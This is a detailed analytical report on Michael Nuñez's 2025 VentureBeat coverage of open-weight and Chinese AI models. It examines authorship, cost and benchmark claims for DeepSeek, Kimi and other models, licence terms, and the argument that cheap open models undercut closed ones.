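# Michael Nuñez's coverage of open-weight and Chinese AI models at VentureBeat

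## Who Michael Nuñez is and which articles are his

Michael Nuñez is an American technology journalist who was editorial director of VentureBeat, a San Francisco news site about AI in business, until 2026. In 2025 he wrote news articles on AI models that anyone can download and run, including models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Baidu. VentureBeat ran many other stories on the subject, some by his colleagues and several with no confirmed writer. A common theme of the coverage was that Chinese developers were giving away models close to the best American ones. This threatened American companies' prices and raised doubts about the US government's attempt to slow Chinese AI by restricting chip sales.

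### Career

Nuñez studied journalism at the University of Missouri and worked at Newsweek and Popular Science before becoming an editor at Gizmodo, then at Mashable and Forbes. His best-known work is a 2016 Gizmodo series on Trending Topics, the list of news stories that Facebook showed its users. According to his website, the series revealed that human curators helped decide which stories were trending and included allegations that they had suppressed conservative news. The chair of the Senate Commerce Committee demanded answers from Mark Zuckerberg, and Facebook later fired the whole curation team.

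Nuñez left journalism during the pandemic for a marketing job at Playground Global, a venture capital firm. In autumn 2024 he said on a public relations trade podcast, Big Valley Marketing's *Michael Nuñez, Editorial Director at VentureBeat*, that he tried ChatGPT in November 2022, decided it would drive the next wave of technology, and returned to journalism at VentureBeat a few months later, although another venture firm would have paid him more. His VentureBeat author page describes his job as leading the site's coverage of AI and enterprise data. Chris Roush (2026), in *VentureBeat editorial director departs*, reported on 4 September 2026 that Nuñez had left after three years as editorial director. Roush gave no reason and named no new employer.

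The podcast predates DeepSeek's fame, so he didn't discuss how he chose those stories, but he did describe how he thought news should sound. He argued that wire services write to a formula, whereas in digital media "my voice is so strong" that readers cannot get the news without it. He also recalled a 2023 panel on AI in journalism where he decided to be the "pro AI guy" and spoke in "very hyperbolic terms", hoping to be quoted. His articles are written as confidently as the interview would lead a reader to expect.

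### Whom VentureBeat writes for

VentureBeat's readers are mostly people who choose, buy or build software for companies. Its partnerships director told Outshift (2024), a Cisco unit then sponsoring VentureBeat's coverage, that they were senior executives and developers. The company narrowed its focus further in April 2025, when it spun off its video game site. Its founder, Matt Marshall, said the new purpose was to "help enterprise leaders integrate AI into every workflow" (Roush, 2025, *VentureBeat spins off GamesBeat to focus on AI*). In a note to readers, he asked those "building with AI" to "keep us bookmarked".

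This readership shapes what goes into a story about a new model. When Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, released its Qwen3 models that same month, VentureBeat gave a section of the launch story to "enterprise decision-makers". It said that engineering teams could switch existing software to Qwen3 "in hours instead of weeks", that the licence removed most legal obstacles to commercial use, and that a company running the model on its own premises could log and inspect all its inputs and outputs. It also said that buyers should still review what it meant to depend on a vendor in China.

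Nuñez wrote for the same buyer in his December 2025 VentureBeat article on DeepSeek V3.2. He judged that for enterprise customers "the value proposition is compelling", but warned that concerns about data residency (the country where a customer's data is stored, and so whose laws apply to it) might limit adoption. Buyers reasonably ask about price, licence, ease of switching and the location of data, but they want answers within hours of a release, when often little is available besides the developer's own figures and the first reactions on social media.

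### Open, closed and downloadable

An insurance company that wants software to summarise its customers' letters could use a closed model such as OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI keeps the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, on machines it controls. The insurer's software sends each letter to those machines through a paid API, a connection between the two companies' programs, and receives a summary. OpenAI charges by the number of tokens (short words or pieces of words) in the letter and the summary.

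With an open-weight model, the insurer can self-host, which means downloading the weights and running the model on machines it owns or rents. The insurer keeps control of the letters and pays no developer by the token, but it does pay for hardware, electricity and staff. Those costs are considerable for the largest models. DeepSeek V3.1 takes up about 700 gigabytes, and VentureBeat expected many customers to have cloud companies run it for them. A customer that does this uses an API again, but can choose which company runs the model. Running the finished model to get an answer is called inference, whoever does it, and the earlier process that produces the weights is called training.

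"Open source" is a stricter term than "open-weight". It means that the developer has published everything needed to study, change and rebuild a model, including the training data and the code. VentureBeat's writers often used it for models that were only open-weight, and Nuñez did too. When OpenAI promised a downloadable model in March 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it an "open-weight language model". The headline of Nuñez's report, *OpenAI to release open-source model as AI economics force strategic shift* (2025), used "open-source" instead. In the V3.2 article, he also called DeepSeek's models open source and listed weights, training code and documentation among the things that anyone could download, but he did not list training data. That omission matters a good deal to a researcher who wants to know what the model learned from, but hardly at all to the insurer, which wants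 to run the model and perhaps adjust it.

### The release that set off the coverage

DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that works through a problem in written steps before answering, on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek had reportedly built it for a small fraction of what American competitors spent. Within a week, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had lost nearly $600 billion in market value, its largest loss ever, according to VentureBeat's *Cerebras becomes the world’s fastest host for DeepSeek R1*.

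Nuñez covered R1 for VentureBeat, but colleagues wrote some of the site's main stories on it, including Marshall's "How DeepSeek outpaced OpenAI at a fraction of the cost". The site's early verdict on DeepSeek should therefore not be attributed to Nuñez alone.

### Which articles are his

Blogs often repost VentureBeat's stories without the writer's name, and news digests often credit only the site. Three articles on open-weight or Chinese models can be confidently attributed to Nuñez: the report on OpenAI's plan, a November 2025 story on an ERNIE model from the Chinese search company Baidu, and the V3.2 article.

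Four other articles from 2025 are plausibly his. The first covers Cerebras, an American chip company that began offering a smaller version of R1 from its own data centres; Cerebras (2025) announced the service on 30 January. The second, from March, covers an updated DeepSeek V3 that could run on a single expensive Apple desktop computer. Part of it survives in Slashdot's *DeepSeek-V3 Now Runs At 20 Tokens Per Second On Mac Studio*, which credits VentureBeat but no individual. The third, from July, covers Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI. Part of it survives in Slashdot's *China's Moonshot Launches Free AI Model Kimi K2*, which also credits VentureBeat but no individual. The fourth, from August, covers DeepSeek V3.1.

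The style of the V3.1 article is some evidence that Nuñez wrote it. Its headline and that of the V3.2 article both say that DeepSeek "just dropped" something. Both articles have a late section on what DeepSeek's achievement "means for the future of AI competition", and both end by describing that competition as one over who gives the technology away. This looks like one writer's habit, but it could equally be a house template or the result of shared software. Nuñez told the 2023 panel that by the end of that year AI would touch every piece VentureBeat published. The V3.1 article also contains some of the boldest claims in the coverage, including that the scarcity of advanced AI "was always manufactured, not inevitable". Attributing those claims to Nuñez because of a resemblance would be unfair to him if the guess were wrong, so this report attributes them to VentureBeat.

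His social media feed also promoted stories on Mistral 3, a set of models from the French company Mistral, and on Kai-Fu Lee, the Taiwanese-born investor and AI entrepreneur. A link is weaker evidence of authorship than a byline, because an editorial director has good reason to promote his colleagues' work, so it is also unconfirmed that he wrote these two.

| Date | Subject | Writer |
|---|---|---|
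| January 2025 | How DeepSeek "outpaced" OpenAI | Marshall |
| January 2025 | Cerebras hosts a version of R1 | Unconfirmed |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek V3 on an Apple Mac Studio | Unconfirmed |
| March 2025 | OpenAI's plan for an open-weight model | Nuñez |
| April 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen3 | Unconfirmed |
| July 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K2 | Unconfirmed |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Unconfirmed |
| November 2025 | Baidu's ERNIE | Nuñez |
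| December 2025 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Nuñez |

No story on Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama, the best-known American open-weight family, is definitely his. The Qwen3 launch story includes a first-person account of trying Alibaba's chatbot, but that account does not identify the writer. ETCentric's *Alibaba Plans to Take On AI Competitors with Qwen2.5-Max* shows that VentureBeat had also covered that earlier model, but it does not name the writer either. Qwen2.5-Max was available only through an API, so it was Chinese but not open-weight.

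No story on a Chinese model released in 2026 can be firmly attributed to Nuñez either. His colleagues continued to cover Chinese models after he left. Six days after Roush reported the departure, Carl Franzen (2026) covered DeepSeek's newest model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*.

It is hard to judge how much the subject mattered to Nuñez. The selection of work on his website includes 17 VentureBeat articles, most of them about American companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Salesforce, and none about DeepSeek or any other Chinese developer. The newest dates from November 2025, so the V3.2 article may have come too late to be included, but the ERNIE story appeared that same month and is also missing. He seems to have wanted to be known for other work, chiefly interviews and research stories from the American labs.

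### Telling his view from what he reported

Even in an article that Nuñez certainly wrote, much of the content comes from other people. The V3.2 article contains quotations, claims he attributes to a source, his own analysis, and a headline, and a reader has to treat each differently.

This article quotes Chen Fang, who identified himself as a contributor to DeepSeek's project, writing on X that "we came back much bigger", and an unnamed X user who declared, "Rest in peace, ChatGPT." In quoting these posts, Nuñez vouches only that people wrote them. The social media comments he chose all favour DeepSeek, and he includes no assessment of the model from a rival, customer or independent tester. He had told the podcast that original quotes would become more valuable as AI made summarising easy, but this article has none from an interview of his own. Its quotes come from X, DeepSeek's documents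 and a German data protection authority.

Near the top of the piece, Nuñez clearly attributes the performance claims to DeepSeek, writing that the company "claims" its models match or exceed GPT-5 and Google's Gemini. The attribution is less clear further down. He introduces the scores on benchmarks, the fixed sets of test tasks that developers use to compare models, as support for "DeepSeek's claims of parity", and then states one result after another as fact, although the results come from DeepSeek.

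Nuñez's own analysis consists of the claims he makes without citing a source. One example is his conclusion that DeepSeek's progress suggests "export controls alone cannot halt Chinese AI progress". Another is his warning about data residency, which shows that he is not simply an enthusiast. He also hedges, as in his forecast that the most powerful systems "may soon be freely available".

The headline described "insanely powerful" models that "rival" GPT-5. Nuñez bears some responsibility for it, whoever wrote it. At many publications a reporter can fairly disown a headline because an editor writes it, but Nuñez was the senior editor and cared about headlines. Before he joined VentureBeat, he used to quiz Marshall about the site's headline choices. Still, a phrase written to win clicks is poor evidence of a considered opinion.

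The claim that DeepSeek has matched the best American models appears in nearly all of these forms. The first sentence attributes it to the company, and the headline drops the attribution. In the last section, Nuñez writes in his own voice that the release "demonstrates that open-source models can achieve frontier performance". It is fair to hold him to that conclusion, but the evidence for it is still mostly DeepSeek's technical report.

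## What "as good for far less" meant

Most of the articles claimed that the Chinese model was as good as the American one and cost far less. But they used "cost" for several different things, and a model can be cheap in one sense and expensive in another.

A developer pays a training cost before releasing a model and a running cost for the chips and electricity used to answer requests. The price is what it charges customers per million tokens, usually less for input (the text a customer sends) than for output (the text the model writes). The price can be well above the running cost, or below it if the developer wants market share more than profit. The insurance company that wants its letters summarised pays either the price or, if it runs the weights itself, the self-hosting cost, and its bill doesn't show what the developer spent on training.

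| Article | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's open-weight plan, March 2025 | R1 at "5-10%" of "operating cost" | Probably price |
| DeepSeek V3 on a Mac Studio, March 2025 | $9,499 | Hardware for self-hosting |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | $2.50 per million output tokens | Price |
| DeepSeek V3.1, August 2025 | $1.01 against nearly $70 | Price of a whole benchmark run |
| DeepSeek V3.2, December 2025 | $0.70 against $2.40 per million tokens | Estimated running cost |

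### R1: 5-10%, 3-5% or 1%

In his article on OpenAI's plan, Nuñez wrote, without naming a source, that R1 "reportedly matches OpenAI's performance at just 5-10% of the operating cost". OpenAI doesn't publish what its models cost to run, so the figure probably began as a comparison of prices. At launch, DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for its reasoning model, o1. R1's price was 3.7% of o1's, which fits an earlier VentureBeat story by a colleague that put R1 at "just 3%-5% of the cost". BestHub's *DeepSeek R1*, a developer site's account of the launch, described R1's API calls as 90-95% cheaper than competing services, which is equivalent to Nuñez's 5-10% but refers to price.

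VentureBeat's coverage also put R1 at 1% of American competitors' cost. R1's price was not that low, so the figure presumably refers to training. DeepSeek later said that training R1 on 512 Nvidia H800 chips cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model, according to ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water*. If that $6.3 million total was 1% of a rival's spending, the rival spent $630 million on one model. OpenAI has not said what o1 cost, so the 1% figure depends on a guess about American spending.

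DeepSeek's side of the comparison is narrow too. TBPN Digest (2025), a summary of a technology talk show, pointed out that the $6 million leaves out research, wear on the hardware and repeated experiments. It also repeated an estimate that DeepSeek had spent over half a billion dollars on chips since 2021. Both numbers can be right, because a company might repeat the final training run for about $6 million, but only if it already had the chips, staff and training method.

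### V3.1: a dollar for 225 exercises

VentureBeat reported that DeepSeek V3.1 scored 71.6% on the Aider benchmark at "roughly $1.01 per complete coding task", against nearly $70 for comparable systems. Aider is a programming assistant, and its developer, Paul Gauthier, tests models on 225 hard exercises in six programming languages. A model that fails an exercise gets a second attempt with the test results. Gauthier's leaderboard lists a dollar cost for each model, which Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* defines as the cost of "running the entire evaluation". The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Aider Polyglot leaderboard results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, interpreted the figure the same way.

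So $1.01 paid for all 225 exercises. Each exercise cost less than half a cent with V3.1 and about 30 cents with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The comparison came from an X user, Andrew Christianson, who called V3.1 "68 times cheaper." VentureBeat's mistake doesn't change that ratio, because it inflated both costs by the same factor of 225.

VentureBeat told companies with thousands of AI interactions a day that they could save millions of dollars. If each task really saved $69, a company with 1,000 tasks a day would save about $25 million a year. If each task saved 30 cents, the company would save about $110,000, far less than VentureBeat promised.

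Opus 4 was also a convenient comparison because it was so expensive. On Steel.dev's copy of Aider's leaderboard, GPT-5 scored 88.0% for $29.08 at a high reasoning setting and 81.3% for $10.37 at a low one. V3.1 was still 10 to 29 times cheaper, but it failed more than twice as many exercises as GPT-5 did at the high setting. VentureBeat nevertheless wrote that V3.1 matched GPT-5. Christianson had been more careful, claiming a record only among models that answer without reasoning first.

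DeepSeek's own earlier work is a better measure of its progress. A Reddit user quoted in the article noted that the May update of R1 had scored 71.4% for $4.80, so V3.1 delivered the same result for about a fifth of the money. Some of DeepSeek's savings came from shorter answers. Willison's *DeepSeek 3.1* cites Drew Breunig's observation that, even with reasoning switched on, V3.1 matched the R1 update on three other benchmarks with 25-50% fewer tokens.

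### V3.2: how sparse attention saves work

Before a language model generates a token, it weighs the tokens that came before, a step known as attention. In a text of L tokens, the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the work grows with L², and a document twice as long needs four times as much.

DeepSeek Sparse Attention, the main new feature of V3.2's design, uses a small component called the "lightning indexer" to quickly score the relevance of every earlier token. The model then applies full attention only to the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, so this part of the computation grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. At the end of a 128,000-token document, the model attends to 1.6% of the text. DeepSeek first trained the indexer to imitate the full attention of the previous model, V3.1-Terminus, and then trained the whole model to work with the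 selected tokens.

This approach loosens the constraint of fourfold work, though Nuñez wrote in VentureBeat that it "breaks" it. The indexer still has to score every earlier token, and that work still grows with L². The approach saves money because each score takes very little computation. It helps only with long texts. The insurer's two-page letter may contain fewer than 2,048 tokens, in which case there is nothing to leave out.

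The dollar figures in the article are estimates of running cost, not prices. Nuñez wrote that with 128,000 tokens of context, output now cost about $0.70 per million tokens, compared with $2.40 for V3.1-Terminus. In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek estimated such costs by measuring its service on H800 chips and assuming a rent of $2 per chip per hour. It had already cut its prices two months earlier, when it released an experimental version with the same architecture. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek slashes API prices by up to 75 percent*, output fell from $1.68 to $0.42 per million tokens, and input that the system had not recently processed fell from $0.56 to $0.28.

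A drop from $2.40 to $0.70 is a 71% saving, but Nuñez also cited the technical report for a saving of "roughly half" on long inputs. The report's section on running costs doesn't give that figure. He may have taken it from the September announcement, in which DeepSeek (2025) advertised API prices "cut by 50%+".

Even 71% is probably too low, so Nuñez seems to have understated the saving. DeepSeek published the running costs as curves on a chart, and others read different values from it. *DeepSeek Cuts Inference Costs*, a newsletter article on the experimental version, gave a drop from $2.30 to $0.30, while The Decoder reported that output on the longest inputs had become six to seven times cheaper. Both amount to a fall of about 85%.

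### V3.2: the scores

Nuñez copied the scores accurately from DeepSeek's report. The table adds several that he left out. Speciale is a version of V3.2 that DeepSeek allowed to reason at greater length.

| Test | V3.2 | V3.2-Speciale | GPT-5 (high) | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, school mathematics | 93.1 | 96.0 | 94.6 | 95.0 |
| HMMT February 2025, school mathematics | 92.5 | 99.2 | 88.3 | 97.5 |
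| GPQA Diamond, graduate science | 82.4 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 91.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 25.1 | 30.6 | 26.3 | 37.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs | 73.1 | – | 74.9 | 76.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, command-line work | 46.4 | – | 35.2 | 54.2 |
| MCP-Mark, use of outside tools | 38.0 | – | 50.9 | 43.1 |

V3.2 scored close to GPT-5 on most of these tests and well ahead on Terminal-Bench, though DeepSeek ran that test with Anthropic's Claude Code software. With other software and without reasoning, V3.2 scored 39.3 on it, still higher than GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro beat the standard V3.2 on every test. Readers couldn't learn this from the article, because Nuñez compared the coding scores only with GPT-5's and omitted the science and expert questions, where Gemini had a large lead.

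DeepSeek's gold-medal results in mathematics and programming competitions came from Speciale. Nuñez noted that it had no internet access or tools, but didn't mention how many attempts it made. For each problem in the International Olympiad in Informatics, DeepSeek generated 500 candidate solutions, filtered out the bad ones and submitted the 50 with the longest reasoning, the most the rules allow. The result is still an achievement, but a customer who sends a question once gets one candidate.

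Speciale's long reasoning also costs money. On Codeforces programming problems, it earned almost the same rating as Gemini but used 77,000 tokens to Gemini's 22,000. DeepSeek listed this inefficiency among V3.2's limits, along with narrower knowledge of the world and weaker performance on complex tasks. Nuñez reported the extra tokens and the knowledge gap, but not the weakness on complex tasks. He also left out DeepSeek's statement in the introduction to *DeepSeek-V3.2* that the gap between closed and open models "appears to be widening". That statement is hard to reconcile with his conclusion that open models had reached the frontier, and DeepSeek presented V3.2 as an attempt to catch up.

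Outside tests put V3.2 close behind the leaders. When testers ran several models through the same software on SWE-bench, V3.2 fixed 70.0% of the bugs, compared with 71.4% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 72.8% for the newer GPT-5.2, according to Tabbit. On SWE-rebench, a separate test of software repair, V3.2 ranked first among open-weight models but used more tokens per problem than any other model tested, according to the leaderboard's notes.

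### What a Mac Studio saves

All the costs so far assume that someone else runs the model. The Apple Mac Studio in VentureBeat's March 2025 story cost $9,499 and ran DeepSeek V3 at more than 20 tokens a second. Awni Hannun, a developer of MLX, the software that ran the model, reported that speed. He used a compressed version that stores each weight in about 4 bits and takes up 352 gigabytes instead of 641 (Willison, 2025). Compression can reduce accuracy, so the compressed version may not exactly match the full model's benchmark scores.

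A Mac generating 20 tokens a second without pause produces about 1.7 million tokens a day. LLM Stats' *Aider-Polyglot Edit* lists DeepSeek's prices for V3 as $1.10 per million output tokens and $0.27 per million input tokens, so a full day's output from the Mac would have cost about $1.90 from DeepSeek. At that rate, the Mac would take almost 14 years to pay for itself. At VentureBeat's figure of just under 200 watts, it would also use about 70 cents of electricity a day at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, which raises the payback time to around 22 years.

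The comparison is worse for real work, because 20 tokens a second is the Mac's speed on a very short prompt. Hardware Corner's *How Fast is Mac Studio M3 Ultra Running the New DeepSeek V3* (2025) reported tests in which the Mac took nearly four minutes to process a prompt of about 16,000 tokens and then generated only 5.8 tokens a second. At those speeds, the insurer would wait more than five minutes for a 500-token summary of a claim file of that length, for which DeepSeek would have charged about half a cent.

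The Mac's low power draw also saves less than it seems to. VentureBeat contrasted it with Nvidia systems that use several kilowatts, but those systems can serve many customers at once, which greatly reduces the cost per token. *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*, from the AI hardware research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the cost of running DeepSeek's 2026 model V4 Pro on one AMD chip at $0.86 per million tokens with about 113 simultaneous requests, and $3.22 with about 14 requests, each answered faster. A company that leaves its own machine idle overnight pays even more per token.

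Running the model locally keeps the insurer's files in its own building and protects the insurer from price rises and from a vendor withdrawing a model. These are good reasons to buy the machine, and they may be decisive for some hospitals or law firms, but saving money on tokens is not a good reason.

Renting V3.2 from an American cloud provider costs about four times DeepSeek's own price. ModelCompare's *DeepSeek V3.2* lists it at $1.85 per million output tokens on Amazon and $1.68 on Microsoft's Azure. To get the lowest price, customers had to send their data to DeepSeek.

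### Equal scores and equal usefulness

VentureBeat's July 2025 story on Kimi K2 went furthest in inferring usefulness from benchmark scores. Moonshot charged $0.15 per million tokens for cached input and $2.50 for output. K2 scored 65.8% on SWE-bench Verified and beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on both LiveCodeBench, a programming test, by 53.7% to 44.7%, and MATH-500, by 97.4% to 92.4%. VentureBeat concluded from these results that K2 "proves" open models had already matched proprietary ones. It added that K2 cost a fraction of what established companies spend on training and inference, but gave no figure for either.

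Moonshot AI claimed less in its release, *Kimi K2*, where it called K2 the best of the "non-thinking" models, a group that excludes reasoning models such as o1. It also warned that K2 might write too many tokens on hard problems, sometimes cutting the answer short, and that it did worse when asked to build a complete software project from a single prompt. VentureBeat mentioned none of this. It described K2's planning of a trip to a London concert as more than a curated demonstration, although Moonshot had chosen the example.

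A benchmark score usually records how often a model succeeds on short tasks with clear answers. The insurer also cares how long an answer takes, how much staff time goes into checking it and what happens when it is wrong. Computing costs also depend on how many tokens the model uses. A model that costs a tenth as much per token but writes three times as many tokens costs 30% as much per task, plus the cost of any retries. SemiAnalysis therefore argues that cost per task matters more than cost per token. In its evaluation of DeepSeek, the US government also compared costs on completed work.

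The low prices still matter despite these objections. V3.1's cost advantage on Aider was at least tenfold, measured over a completed set of tasks with extra tokens included. For routine work that both models do well, a difference of that size can easily outweigh a few points on a benchmark. The mistake in the articles was to treat a few well-chosen tests as evidence about all work.

### The gap in late 2026

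The strongest evidence for the articles' view came after most of them were published. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model of about 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to release the weights later that month. The company claimed that K3 performed "competitively" with Fable 5, then Anthropic's best widely available model, and well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027.

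Some early independent results supported Moonshot. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for building the visible parts of websites, in blind comparisons run by the testing company Arena. K3 tied with GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's broader text ranking. Arena measures which answers people prefer, so its results don't show whether a model can finish a long job without supervision.

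On longer programming tasks, the Chinese models available just before K3 were further behind. In June, Fable 5 scored 70% and GPT-5.5 scored 67% on the 113-task leaderboard in *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Kimi K2.7-Code ranked lower. However, Fable 5 was expensive, at an average of $21.63 per task.

AkitaOnRails' *LLM Benchmarks* (2026), one programmer's August test, found hardly any gap in scores. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 91 for $44.28, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 91 for $5.01, and the smaller V4 Flash scored 90 for $0.82, though both DeepSeek models took about twice as long as Opus. So many models scored 90 to 92 that the test probably can't distinguish good models from very good ones, but a buyer with similar work might reasonably choose V4 Flash.

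The best Chinese open-weight models are now only months behind the best American ones, but DeepSeek's 2025 models are much further back. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp*, part of an index that combines many benchmarks, gives the experimental V3.2 a score of 144, against 173 for the current leader. The model ranked 10th when it came out and now ranks 100th.

Chinese models are no longer always cheaper than American ones. Moonshot's best open-weight model, K3, launched at $15 per million output tokens, well below Fable's $50 but 17 times the $0.87 that DeepSeek charged for V4. By October, according to Amplifying, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, both recent closed models, each cost $10, less than K3 had at launch.

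## The argument that open models undercut closed ones

In a March 2025 VentureBeat article on OpenAI's plan for an open-weight model, Nuñez argued that an open model threatens companies selling closed ones if it is nearly as good and costs far less. The site published a bolder version of this argument in August, in its article on DeepSeek V3.1.

Nuñez observed that open models had caught up in quality, citing R1, and that companies could run them without an API's recurring charges. He inferred that general-purpose models were becoming commodities, which buyers choose by price because suppliers' products are much alike. In his view, developers would have to earn their money from specialised training, industry knowledge and applications. He wrote that selling only closed models "may no longer be viable for most organizations", perhaps including OpenAI. He expected the industry to settle on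 a mix, with some capabilities closed and the core technology more widely available.

Nuñez took his financial evidence from Kai-Fu Lee, who had told Bloomberg Television that OpenAI was spending $7 billion or $8 billion a year at "a massive loss" while a competitor offered an open-source model for free. But heavy spending by a young company doesn't show that its customers will leave, and giving a model away brings in no money to fund the next one. Nuñez also reported that OpenAI had just raised $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, so its investors evidently disagreed with Lee. That makes it hard to accept the article's closing suggestion that the market had left OpenAI "no alternative".

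Similar quality doesn't make products interchangeable either. Vercel, a web hosting company, runs a gateway that connects developers' software to many different models. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports that, in Vercel's data, a model had a half-life of six weeks and most traffic went to models less than two months old. These customers clearly find it easy to switch, but those who keep moving to the newest model presumably think it is better, or at least better value. Switching is also harder when a model sits deep inside a larger system. The American delivery company DoorDash estimated that replacing one such model could take six months, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

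### Was the scarcity manufactured?

In the V3.1 article, VentureBeat argued in its own voice that the best AI had been "artificially scarce", locked behind paywalls and geographic restrictions. It said DeepSeek had shown that this scarcity "was always manufactured, not inevitable".

The argument is partly right. Copying a finished model costs almost nothing, and OpenAI chooses not to let anyone copy GPT-5. But a copy is useless without chips to run it, and every answer takes up time on those chips. VentureBeat wrote that the industry's marginal costs, the costs of supplying one more unit, "approach zero", which is true of downloads but not of inference. VentureBeat also noted that V3.1 needs substantial computing resources and that conventional developers must recoup massive investments through their prices, and both points count against the article's conclusion.

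Anthropic's accounts suggest that the shortage of computing power is real. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had operating expenses of $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic told investors that computing capacity under short-term contracts "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals, and it would have no reason to pay that premium if it had invented the shortage. It had also committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

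Anthropic's costs were still about 85% of revenue by its adjusted measure, which leaves out stock-based pay and some charitable charges. Most of what customers pay therefore goes towards expenses, but these include research and training, so the markup on a single answer can't be calculated from this figure.

Open developers have the same kinds of cost and must find someone else to pay them. Mistral trained Large 3 on about 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, according to The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open-source AI model*. In a joint report with the House's select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that leading Chinese developers were sustaining heavy losses with help from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. If so, state support partly explains their low prices. The Republican chairs of both committees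 want a national effort to build American open models, so they have a reason to stress the subsidies. But the losses would also explain why Chinese developers have begun to tighten their licences.

The committees also found that much of the Chinese developers' apparent progress came from capabilities extracted from American models. If so, that would complicate VentureBeat's argument, because some of the open models' quality would depend on the closed developers they were supposed to displace.

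VentureBeat likened DeepSeek's approach to that of open-source software, which had eventually displaced commercial products across whole industries. Volunteers can improve a program such as Linux a few lines at a time. Outsiders can adapt a released model too, but building the next generation requires another large training run, which someone has to pay for.

### What the licences permit

V3.1 supports the premise about licence fees because DeepSeek released it under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use as long as the copyright notice stays attached. Other models in the coverage have different terms, which sometimes vary within a single family.

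In his March article, Nuñez uses Meta's Llama mainly as evidence of demand, with more than a billion downloads since 2023. Download counts are a poor measure of use, since one company may download a model many times and another may never run it. Meta's licence lets most companies use Llama commercially for free, but the handful of large rivals that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for permission.

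Mistral 3 and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-VL, the model in Nuñez's November 2025 story, both use the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets companies use, change and resell a model if they pass on the licence and mark the files they have changed. VentureBeat presented Mistral as a European alternative whose main rivals were DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. One of Nuñez's colleagues reported in VentureBeat that, two days after releasing ERNIE-4.5-VL, Baidu presented its more capable flagship, ERNIE 5.0, which it kept closed. That is hard to reconcile with the claim in the V3.1 article that Chinese companies increasingly treat advanced AI "as a public good".

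Licence terms can vary even within one Qwen release. Early in 2025 Alibaba released Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads both images and text, in three sizes, each with a different licence, according to *Alibaba’s Answer to DeepSeek*. The smallest was free only for non-commercial use, the middle one used Apache 2.0, and the largest was free for developers with fewer than 100 million monthly users. In April, Alibaba described all its Qwen3 models as open source, according to Fortune (2025).

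By August 2026 Alibaba was again licensing its models on different terms. It released the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 under Apache 2.0 but wrote its own licence for the 2.4-trillion-parameter version, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026). A business that sells access to the larger model, or builds certain work assistants on it, needs a separate licence once its revenue passes $50 million in any 12 months. Internal use is exempt, so the insurance company could summarise its letters with the larger model for free, but a big software firm selling a letter-summarising assistant to insurers might have to pay. eWeek described the smaller model as a way to attract customers whom Alibaba could charge once they grew.

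A buyer who hears that a model is "open source" could be wrong about what the licence allows. Each licence covers a particular release, so a lawyer has to check the exact version and size. An Apache licence is permanent for the version it covers, but it doesn't oblige the developer to offer the next version on the same terms. The right to keep an old version is less useful to customers who replace models every few months. The House Homeland Security Committee noted reports that Beijing had considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models.

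The phrase can also lead a buyer to expect too much transparency. The European Open Source AI Index grades models on openness, including whether approved licences cover everything in a project, such as the data sources and the training code. Mistral has not published the data behind Large 3, although The Decoder called the model "fully open source". VentureBeat was wrong to write, in its article on Mistral 3, that open models give organisations "complete transparency" into how AI systems make decisions. The insurer could inspect all of the model's billions of numbers and still be unable to explain why the model left a complaint out of a summary.

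### What a business gains and takes on

Nuñez was more cautious in his advice to business customers than in his forecast. He wrote that running a model locally could ease concerns about control of data, dependence on one vendor and long-term cost. He thought this mattered most in healthcare, finance and government, where privacy rules had limited the use of cloud services. He also warned that questions about computing requirements and operational complexity "remain unanswered".

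The insurer's strongest reason to self-host is still to keep its files in-house. Its costs also become more predictable because they no longer rise with each letter, but they can still be high.

The insurer would still need powerful hardware. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertises a model that runs on a desktop, but running it takes two Apple Mac Studios with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. The insurer would also need people to install updates, test new versions and fix the system when it fails at night. Open licences generally come without a warranty, so the developer owes the insurer no help. AI News, a trade site, described the choice as paying a premium for a closed model or paying engineers to make an open one work.

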